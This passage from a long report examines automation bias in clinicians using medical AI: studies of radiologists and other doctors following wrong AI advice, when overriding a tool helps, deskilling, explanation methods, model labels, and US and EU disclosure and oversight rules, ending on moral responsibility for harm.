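Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the tool's suggestion was wrong. The experiment may exaggerate the danger in hospitals, where a tool that was wrong 30% of the time would probably soon lose users' trust. But a tool that is rarely wrong gives users little practice in catching its mistakes.

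A smaller experiment had a more encouraging result for experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI's findings were false, inexperienced readers rated 63% as normal without the AI but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of change among the very experienced readers could partly be luck.

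In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict whether the AI would help a radiologist, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more from it. The AI's errors mattered more than these factors, as radiologists tended to do worse when its predictions were inaccurate. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a tool is safe just because senior staff will be using it.

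*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2024) tested whether time pressure makes checking harder. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to replace an initially correct answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

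Warning clinicians that a tool is unreliable may not stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice despite such a warning.

Researchers have since found similar effects with large language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice containing deliberate errors on three of the cases. They scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

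A clinician who reads an image correctly may still let a wrong AI estimate change the decision that follows. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents (doctors training as specialists) read breast images and saw a language model's estimate of the risk. When the estimate was wrong, their BI-RADS ratings did not get significantly worse, but their management decisions did. In 19% of the cases they had rated correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A supervisor who looked only at the ratings would have thought the residents were checking the AI successfully.

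Agreement with a tool can also mislead. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why residents changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, and not necessarily because they had seen anything new in the image.

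### What overriding can achieve

These experiments reflect a logical limit on what checking can achieve. If a clinician overrides the tool whenever they disagree, the final decisions are the ones the clinician would have made alone, and if the clinician never overrides it, they are the tool's. The two together can be more accurate than either alone only if the clinician can tell, when they disagree, whether the tool is right.

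Suppose a doctor and a tool each answer a yes-or-no question about 100 patients. The doctor is right about 80 and the tool about 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, the results would be:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 |

The doctor and the tool disagree about 26 of the 100 patients. If the doctor always overrides the tool, 80 decisions are right, and if the doctor always follows it, 90 are. Tossing a coin over each disagreement would give 85 right decisions on average. A doctor who settled every disagreement correctly would reach 98, because the doctor and the tool are both wrong about the other two patients.

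More generally, let *b* be the number of patients about whom both are right, *t* the number about whom only the tool is right, and *d* the number about whom only the doctor is right. If the doctor gives way in a share *g* of the *t* cases and stands firm in a share *f* of the *d* cases, the number of correct decisions is

*b* + *gt* + *fd*

The doctor improves on the tool only if *fd* is greater than (1 − *g*)*t*, that is, only if correcting the tool's mistakes helps more patients than rejecting its correct advice harms.

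Suppose the doctor keeps their own answer in seven of the eight cases where only the doctor is right. If the doctor also accepts the tool's answer in 12 of the 18 cases where only the tool is right, 91 decisions are correct, one more than the tool would get right alone. If the doctor accepts it in only nine of those 18, 88 are correct. The tool has still helped the doctor, but the patients would have done better if the doctor had always accepted its answers.

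Research on clinicians working with AI often cannot distinguish between these outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 86% reported positive results, mostly on short-term measures rather than on what happened to patients. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did by itself. The other 31 could show that AI helped the clinicians, but not that the clinicians improved on the AI. The review also cites an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which clinician-AI teams seldom did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

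Clinicians are most likely to settle a disagreement with the tool correctly when they have information it did not use. Hart, the Nevada nurse, had seen the dialysis catheter. The lung specialists could look through older scans that may not have affected the tool's result. Even a very experienced clinician who only looks at the same X-ray again has much less evidence to judge by.

### When the tool is much more accurate

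Overriding a tool becomes harder to justify as tools improve. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported a study in which the company's diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

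If both percentages held for the same 100 hard cases, the AI would be wrong about 17 of them. Even if a physician were right about all 17, only the AI would be right in another 64. A physician who caught all 17 mistakes would still have to reject fewer than 17 of those 64 correct diagnoses to do better than accepting every answer. A physician who always preferred their own diagnosis would be right in only 36 cases.

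If the AI's and the physician's mistakes were unrelated, only the physician would be right in about six cases, and only the AI in about 53. When just one was right, it would be the AI about nine times in ten. A physician with that record needs a specific reason to override the AI, such as a test result that rules out its diagnosis, rather than a general feeling that the diagnosis is wrong.

These figures do not mean that doctors should always defer to the AI. The physicians were generalists, and specialists would probably have done better on cases in their own field. The physicians also had no patient to examine in the simulation, which removed one of their main advantages. On a ward, mistakes in the patient's record may also make the AI less accurate.

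Some researchers would prefer that clinicians not check every output. The cardiologist Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, argue for clearly separating the work of AI from that of radiologists, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). In that article, Rajpurkar says medicine is "stuck between distrust and dependence". An AI might handle some kinds of case by itself while radiologists concentrate on those where they help most.

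This would avoid the difficulty of overriding the AI case by case, but somebody would have to decide in advance, from test results, which cases it could handle. Rajpurkar also told Radiology Today that the evidence on bias comes from fairly narrow tools and may not apply to more general models. His company makes a system that looks for many conditions at once, so he has a commercial interest here, but the experiments on mammograms and aneurysms did involve narrow tasks.

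### Losing the skill to check

A clinician's ability to check a tool may also decline as they use it. Four Polish centres introduced AI that helps doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors at these centres performed without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

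This observational study covered only a few months, and something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. But the drop is worth taking seriously because it was large and happened among doctors who already had the skill. Trainees who always work with AI might never fully acquire it.

If a doctor's own accuracy falls, the doctor will be able to catch fewer of the tool's mistakes. The doctor may not notice the decline, because the combined results of doctor and tool can stay good for as long as the tool works. The problem would appear when the tool failed or the hospital switched it off. One of the lung specialists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed was already reluctant to write a report when technical problems made the AI results unavailable.

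Hospitals could have clinicians do some of their work without the tool and compare their results over time. Clinicians could also record their judgement before looking at the output, which would give them practice and give the hospital a record of how often the clinician and the tool were each right. The radiologists in the three departments already formed their own view first, though this alone did not lead them to use the tool's results carefully.

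### Disagreement and second opinions

One common view in philosophy is that people should become less confident when someone equally well informed and capable disagrees with them, because that person is as likely to be right as they are. If two radiologists with similar track records disagree about a scan, neither has much reason to assume that the other made the mistake.

An AI tool is seldom a peer in this sense. It may be much more accurate than the clinician, as in Microsoft's study, or much less, and it may have different information. A clinician cannot question an opaque tool as they would a colleague. They know only that its answer differs from theirs and, if someone has measured its accuracy, how often it is right.

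*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that clinicians should be able to understand how a model arrives at its recommendation, so that they can decide whether to keep or change their own judgement. This would help in cases such as Kang's, where the reason for the taxane was missing. Experiments have tested the separate question of whether developers' explanations help clinicians spot errors.

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2022) proposes a way to handle disagreement without such an explanation. AI would give the second opinion that a doctor might otherwise seek from a colleague. The doctor in charge could go ahead if the AI agreed, and another doctor would give an opinion if it disagreed. This "rule of disagreement" saves colleagues' time and leaves the final decision, and the responsibility for it, with people.

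Under this rule, a doctor who disagrees with the AI has to think again but does not have to defer to it, which suits a tool that cannot explain itself. The rule does not catch cases where the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, which may be common if the AI learned from doctors' past diagnoses. The second doctor also needs to reach an opinion before seeing the AI's, or automation bias could affect both doctors.

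The rule could also create a lot of work. In the breast department that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, the radiologists disagreed with the tool about most patients. Each radiologist saw over 100 patients a day, and so would have needed more than 50 second opinions daily.

A hospital could instead require a second opinion only when the disagreement would change the patient's treatment and the clinician cannot explain the disagreement by information the tool lacked. Kang's disagreement would qualify, because it affected the choice of chemotherapy and nothing in the patient's case explained the program's advice. A radiologist would not need a second opinion if an older scan showed that a marked area had not changed for five years.

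The second opinion also has to come from someone who can settle the question. In a case as hard as those in Microsoft's study, another generalist would probably be wrong too, so a specialist would be a better choice. Still, two doctors independently reaching the same unusual diagnosis would be a good reason to doubt the AI. A test whose result should differ between the doctor's diagnosis and the AI's would also be better than asking another generalist, because it provides new evidence about the patient without anyone having to understand the system.

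In an emergency there may be no time for either. Hart's refusal to give the fluid led to a second opinion only because a doctor happened to overhear the argument. A hospital that relies on its staff to catch an alert's mistakes should tell them whom to call. It should also tell them that they may delay the standard treatment while they call if the patient's condition makes that treatment dangerous.

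## What developers can and must tell clinicians

Clinicians might catch more of a system's mistakes if they knew what its developer knows about its weaknesses. The developer can explain each output, build a model simple enough for clinicians to understand, or document what the system is for and where it fails. These methods convey different parts of what the developer knows about the system's mechanism, data, test results and failures. American and European law requires some disclosure, but the information often reaches only the hospital that buys the system.

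### How Shapley values divide up a score

A post hoc explanation uses a second method to account for a model's output after the model has produced it. To explain scores based on vital signs and laboratory results, developers often use Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the gains from a cooperative game fairly among its players. In a clinical score, the players are the patient's measurements, and the gain is the difference between the patient's score and a reference score.

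Suppose a model uses only fever and low blood pressure to estimate the risk of sepsis. Its estimate is 4% for a patient with neither, 10% with fever alone, 14% with low blood pressure alone and 40% with both. To explain the 40%, the software starts at 4% and adds the two findings in each possible order, recording how many percentage points the estimate rises with each one.

| | Added by fever | Added by low blood pressure |
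|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 6 | 30 |
| Low blood pressure first | 26 | 10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 16 | 20 |

The clinician would see that fever contributed 16 points and low blood pressure 20, which together with the original 4 make 40.

With *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every group *S* of the other inputs, including the empty group. |*S*| is the number of inputs in the group, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it has only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before input *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to the group. With 50 inputs, there are hundreds of trillions of groups for each input, so software usually samples the groups or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

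Even correct Shapley values can mislead, because different models can have the same ones. A second model might add 16 points for fever and 20 for low blood pressure, whatever else is wrong with the patient. It would also estimate 40% and have the same Shapley values. But if the fever turned out to be a faulty thermometer reading, the first model's estimate would fall to 14% and the second's to 24%.

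The values also depend on the reference patient. In the worked sepsis score, the woman on beta-blockers had a heart rate of 85. This raises the log-odds by 0.2 compared with a patient whose rate is 80, but lowers them by 0.4 compared with one whose rate is 95. A display can therefore show the same heart rate as a sign of sepsis or as a sign against it, depending on the reference.

Explanation software often "removes" a measurement by replacing it with values from other patients. This can produce combinations that no real patient has, such as someone on a ventilator with the oxygen needs of a healthy person. The explanation then partly reflects how the model treats impossible patients.

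A clinician can learn from Shapley values which inputs the model used and something about its mechanism, but nothing about its training data or accuracy. They can still be useful, since a nurse who saw that a normal heart rate had lowered the woman's score might remember the beta-blocker.

### What a saliency map leaves out

The best-known explanation for images is a saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the result. In the basic version, the software calculates how much a network's score for, say, pneumonia would change if one pixel became slightly brighter (the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel). It repeats this for every pixel and colours those with the largest effects.

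Such maps are often speckled, so the SmoothGrad method adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps. Another method, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network, whose units respond to whole regions, and produces a broad patch of colour.

A heat map shows which areas of an image the network was sensitive to, but not which features in those areas it responded to. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) discusses a heat map for a chest X-ray with pneumonia. The coloured area contains parts of the lung that would interest a radiologist and others that would not. The network might have responded to cloudy tissue, the edge of the heart or an irrelevant texture. The radiologist has to guess, and will probably assume that the network responded to the features a radiologist would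 have looked for.

Some saliency maps reveal little about the network. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced trained networks' weights with random numbers, which erased what the networks had learned. Several methods still produced similar maps, so those maps must have been highlighting features of the image, such as edges, rather than what the network had learned. Basic saliency maps and Grad-CAM did change, as they should.

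### Whether explanations help clinicians

Much of the scepticism about post hoc explanations in medicine dates from 2021. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues pointed out that many explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first one's outputs. The second model can produce the same outputs in a different way, so its explanations may make a doctor more confident without improving their understanding of the original. They wanted regulators to concentrate on testing, including tests of how clinicians use a system in practice. Ghassemi and colleagues also thought that thorough validation was a better safeguard for individual patients, although explanations could help developers audit a system.

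The problem of imitation does not arise for a simple sepsis score, because the developer can display the actual calculation.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a later experiment, tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad model. It gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Some predictions came from models deliberately biased, for example, to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-ray, which might have exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant areas.

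Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. The table shows how far the AI changed this, in percentage points.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations made no significant difference when the model was biased. The study was an online survey with no patients at risk, so the clinicians may have been less careful than usual. But a hurried clinician on a ward may not study a heat map any more closely.

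*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) reports a simulation in which 19 intensive-care doctors received safe and deliberately unsafe treatment recommendations, with explanations beside them. The doctors looked longer at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones, but they did not look longer at the explanations for the unsafe ones. The time they spent looking at an explanation also did not match how useful they said it was.

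Newer research has not made explanations look much more useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight (16%) of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its prediction, then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The gain after adding the map was about seven correct answers out of 875, and could also have come from looking at the scans again. Another study in the review found that people preferred counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to produce a different result, but its 118 participants were not experts.

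Satisfaction is a poor measure because a clinician can find a wrong explanation convincing. A better test is to give clinicians explanations known to be wrong. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did this in ten cases by shuffling which patient details went with which contributions to a recommended insulin dose, without telling the doctors. If a shuffled explanation reassures doctors as much as a real one, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

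Explanations have a better record as a tool for developers. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting in-hospital deaths among intensive-care patients that treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign of imminent death. Its predictions would go wrong if the pattern of visits changed. A developer with time to examine the model could notice this and remove the input before any clinician saw a score. But explanations do not always distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that the same inputs may contribute most to both.

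### Models simple enough to read

A developer can avoid the need for a second method by building a model that people can read. The best-known example used to argue for this is a pneumonia model that classified patients with asthma as low risk. In the original 1990s project, a neural network predicted deaths better than logistic regression, with an area under the curve of 0.86 against 0.77. The researchers discovered the asthma problem because a separate program, trained on the same data, wrote out its rules. They then chose the less accurate regression over the network.

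In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues tried to avoid that sacrifice with a generalised additive model:

log-odds = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

Here β is a starting value, and each *f* is a curve showing how one measurement affects the predicted risk. Logistic regression allows only straight lines, but these curves can bend, so the risk can stay level until a certain age and then climb. The model also has terms for some pairs of measurements, which a doctor can view as a coloured grid. Anyone who looked up asthma could see that it lowered the predicted risk and ask the developer to correct that one term.

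On data from about 14,000 pneumonia patients, this model had an area under the curve of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read. At least in this case, using a readable model did not reduce accuracy.

The objection that readable models are less accurate is stronger for images, because a single pixel of a mammogram means nothing by itself, so nobody can write a useful curve for it. Complex models may be more accurate for scores too. Epic's second sepsis model, which uses trees, outperformed its readable predecessor, though the trees were not the only change.

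Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a less accurate but more interpretable system can still be better for patients. Clinicians may refuse to use a system they do not understand, and patients then gain nothing from its accuracy. The benefit to patients also depends on how clinicians and patients interpret the output. The paper suggests that preferring accurate black boxes may itself be a "lethal prejudice", the phrase London used for the opposite preference.

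A variation on the earlier example shows how they could be right. In that example, a doctor who was right about 80 patients in 100 used a tool that was right about 90, and together they were right about only 88 when the doctor accepted half of the tool's corrections. Suppose that a readable tool is right about only 87 patients, but its visible reasoning leads the doctor to accept 80% of its corrections and to reject its advice in 90% of the cases where the doctor had been right and the tool was wrong. About 93 decisions would then be correct, more than either tool would get right alone.

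Readable models may not help people this much. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked about 3,800 people to predict apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. The participants were laypeople, whereas a doctor who saw asthma listed as a protective factor would have the medical knowledge to object. Still, the experiment makes it risky to assume that readability will make up for lost accuracy.

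A readable model gives clinicians the mechanism and the inputs, but they still need documentation for the rest.

### What a label can tell a clinician

The simplest way to pass on facts about data, performance and failures is to write them down. The team behind Sepsis Watch at Duke wrote a one-page "Model Facts" label, based on drug labels. *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), notes that the first label was for Sepsis Watch and that anyone may adapt it. In the original, the team told staff not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because it had not been trained or tested on patients there.

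A label for the invented sepsis score might contain the entries below. Most are more useful to one reader than to the other.

| Item | Entry | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Prompts an examination of adults in the emergency department; not for ruling out sepsis | Clinician |
| Training data | 80,000 visits to three city hospitals, 2021–2023 | Hospital |
| Definition of sepsis | Sepsis-3 | Hospital |
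| Performance | Sensitivity 80% overall, 60% in patients taking beta-blockers | Both |
| Known failure | Score too low when a drug slows the heart | Clinician |
| Updates | Version 2.1, March 2026; next review in 12 months | Hospital |

The label could have prevented the delay in Ibrahim and Hudson's case, even though it includes almost nothing about the mechanism. A clinician who had read the fourth and fifth rows would not have taken a low score as a reason to make the woman wait.

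*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) lists seven questions for clinicians to ask before trusting a tool, including whether researchers studied similar patients, how they defined what the model predicts, and what happens when it is wrong. A good label answers most of them. The hospital and the vendor need to answer the last question, about who is accountable when the tool fails, before the tool goes into use.

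A label can list only the failures the developer has looked for, and a vendor has little commercial reason to look hard. A busy clinician may also never open the label. The electronic record already shows which patients take beta-blockers, so a developer could program the alert to display a warning for those patients only, when the clinician needs it. Staff will stop reading these warnings if a screen shows too many, so the developer would have to choose the failures most likely to hurt someone.

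### The American test of independent review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The software must:

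1. not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic or monitoring device;
2. display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline;
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional;
4. be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software meeting all four criteria is exempt from device regulation. Software that fails any of them can be a regulated device. A neural network that analyzes medical images fails the first criterion, no matter how clear its explanations are.

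The fourth criterion is a condition for avoiding regulation as a device, so it does not oblige developers to inform clinicians. A developer that wants to keep its model secret can accept regulation instead, and the FDA may then examine evidence that clinicians never see.

The FDA recommends that developers who want the exemption use the software or its labelling to state the intended use and patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. That description should let a professional judge whether the data represent their own patients, and it should mention groups in which performance is untested or highly variable. The output should also provide relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data. With such a warning, clinicians at Mass General Brigham could have known when the sepsis model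 was only assuming that a patient was on room air.

The guidance applies these recommendations "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary", so secrecy does not excuse a developer from giving the plain-language account. The account need only summarise the general approach, such as statistical modelling or machine learning, at a level that suits the user. The FDA says that understanding how the logic applied to a patient will help a clinician, but it does not ask for the weights. A company could probably keep its formula secret and still qualify, provided it disclosed enough about the inputs, data and tests. The guidance is non-binding, so a developer may satisfy the statute in some other way.

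The FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It also cites automation bias, which it says increases when people must act quickly. For example, the agency does not intend to regulate software that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the software predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

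A sepsis alert that calls for immediate treatment seems to fall on the regulated side of that line. This makes sense because Hart could hardly have read a validation report while the patient's blood pressure was falling, so someone else needed to check the alert beforehand. The line is blurred in practice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical", and according to The National Law Review, the term could cover many healthcare settings.

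The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with the current version on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency did not ask for public comment before the 6 January release, and calls the omission unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI.

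The recommendations call for only the facts about the individual patient and the missing data to appear in the output, where a nurse would see them. The rest may appear in "the software or labeling", so a vendor could put the entire account of training and testing in a manual that only the hospital's purchasing team opens.

### The source-attribute rule and its repeal

A separate American rule covered much of what a label should contain. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record systems, and hospitals need certified systems to avoid Medicare payment cuts. Its HTI-1 rule, announced in December 2023, required developers of these systems to disclose "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supplied. HHS (2023), the US health department, said the rule would give clinical users "a consistent, baseline set of information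 about the algorithms they use".

From January 2025, developers had to disclose 31 attributes. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) groups them into nine categories, including purpose, external validation, performance, update schedule and uses that the developer warns against. The rule did not cover companies that sold predictive tools without making certified records, but it did cover Epic's sepsis model because Epic makes such records. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says users had to be able to reach the information through direct display, drill-down or a link. A nurse could in principle have read it during a shift, but would have had to look for it.

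That requirement is about to end. According to The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), ONC published a rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026 that removes all the source-attribute requirements from 28 December. It also removes a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropped only 14 altogether, but it still removed the disclosure requirements.

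ONC gave its reasons in its December 2025 proposal, available from GovInfo. Developers had told it that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use source attributes. After almost a year, ONC knew of no public evidence "that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at one. It knew of no hospital that had dropped a bad algorithm, or tested one on local data, because of the rule. In 2024 ONC had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, but it now concluded that such benefits were not appearing. It also wanted to comply with a presidential order on removing barriers to AI, and it accepted that regulating record companies but not their competitors was unfair.

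The point about busy clinicians is convincing and fits the eye-tracking results. But the lack of public evidence that anyone used the disclosures is weak support for repeal, because hospitals didn't have to record who opened them or what those readers did next. The reports that nobody read the disclosures came from the companies that had to write them. Even if no nurse ever used the information, a hospital committee could have used it to choose between two sepsis tools.

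Hospitals evidently saw some value in the decision-support requirements. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements as they were. In a letter on the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. According to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians objected that repeal would leave them to vet AI by themselves. It adds that ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

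The Regulatory Review had suggested keeping the disclosures, making them machine-readable and using them for continuous monitoring. This would have answered ONC's best argument, because software could then check whether a tool was being applied outside its intended use without waiting for a clinician to click a link.

Developers may still have to disclose some of this information under customer contracts, FDA requirements or anti-discrimination law, as The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) points out. A large hospital group can insist on a label when it negotiates, but a small rural hospital, which is also less likely to test its tools, will probably have to take what the vendor offers.

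### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the duty to inform between the provider, which is usually the developer, and the deployer, which is the person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally. In a hospital, the deployer is normally the hospital. The main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale.

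Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and need for human oversight. Some of the most useful information is required only conditionally, including performance in specific groups ("when appropriate") and features that help to explain the output ("where applicable"). The instructions are meant for the deployer, so a provider could comply by sending the hospital a thorough manual.

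Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Those logs may help an investigator work out what went into a particular score.

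How much the clinician learns therefore depends on whom the hospital chooses as overseer. If it chose a nurse like Hart to oversee sepsis alerts, it would have to train the nurse in the alerts' weaknesses and give the nurse the authority to refuse them. If it chose a manager in the IT department, the nurse might learn nothing new. The Act does not require everyone who acts on a system's output to be one of the system's overseers.

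None of these duties yet applies to medical devices. They were due to take effect in August 2027, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's summary gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that these dates apply to the part of the Act containing all three articles. The Act's list of stand-alone systems includes those for emergency patient triage, so a tool like the one in Ibrahim and Hudson's case may face the earlier deadline.

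The duties could change again before they take effect. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the medical-device rules the primary framework for these products. Those rules already require instructions that state a device's purpose, performance and known risks. Unlike Article 26, they do not require the hospital to assign oversight of the system to someone competent who has the authority to overrule it.

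## Who is morally responsible when a patient is harmed

A developer may put a warning in a manual, a hospital may file the manual away, and a nurse may then act on a score without knowing when it fails. If the patient is harmed, each of them can blame another. Whether any of them deserves blame depends on what they controlled and what they knew or should have known.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for a harm. The control condition requires that the harm resulted from something the person did or failed to do, and that the person could have acted otherwise. The knowledge condition requires that the person understood what they were doing and what might follow. In the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra applies the knowledge condition to doctors who use AI. To meet it, they must be aware of the consequences of how they use a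 system and of the alternatives, including not relying on it at all.

Ignorance only sometimes excuses a doctor. Mishra contrasts a doctor who fails to cure a patient because nobody has discovered a treatment with one who fails because they did not pay attention in medical school. The inattentive doctor is to blame for the earlier failure to learn, which philosophers call a "benighting act".

They disagree about when a benighting act deserves blame. On the strictest view, the doctor must have known at the time that ignoring the lecture was wrong, which would excuse many people. Others think it is enough that the ignorance came from laziness, overconfidence or a lack of curiosity. Mishra leans towards the more practical test of whether the person could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and thinks people are less to blame for ignorance that was hard to correct.

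In Ibrahim and Hudson's sepsis case, the staff controlled the decision to make the woman wait. Suppose they did not know that the score was too low in people taking beta-blockers. Not knowing would be their fault if their training had covered this, but not if they could have found out only by testing the score on thousands of records.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that some machines can do harm for which nobody meets both conditions. An operator has control over an ordinary machine because the manual describes what it will do. Anyone who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results as long as it works as described. For example, someone who burns their house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

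A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement because its behaviour changes after the manufacturer sells it. Matthias imagined a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing her to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building decided it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which seemed unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

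One of Matthias's examples is a neural network that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, in places with no senior pathologist to check the results. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. A false alarm can cause a healthy person great distress and expense. Matthias thinks it would still be unjust to hold the programmer responsible, provided everyone knew the system's limitations beforehand.

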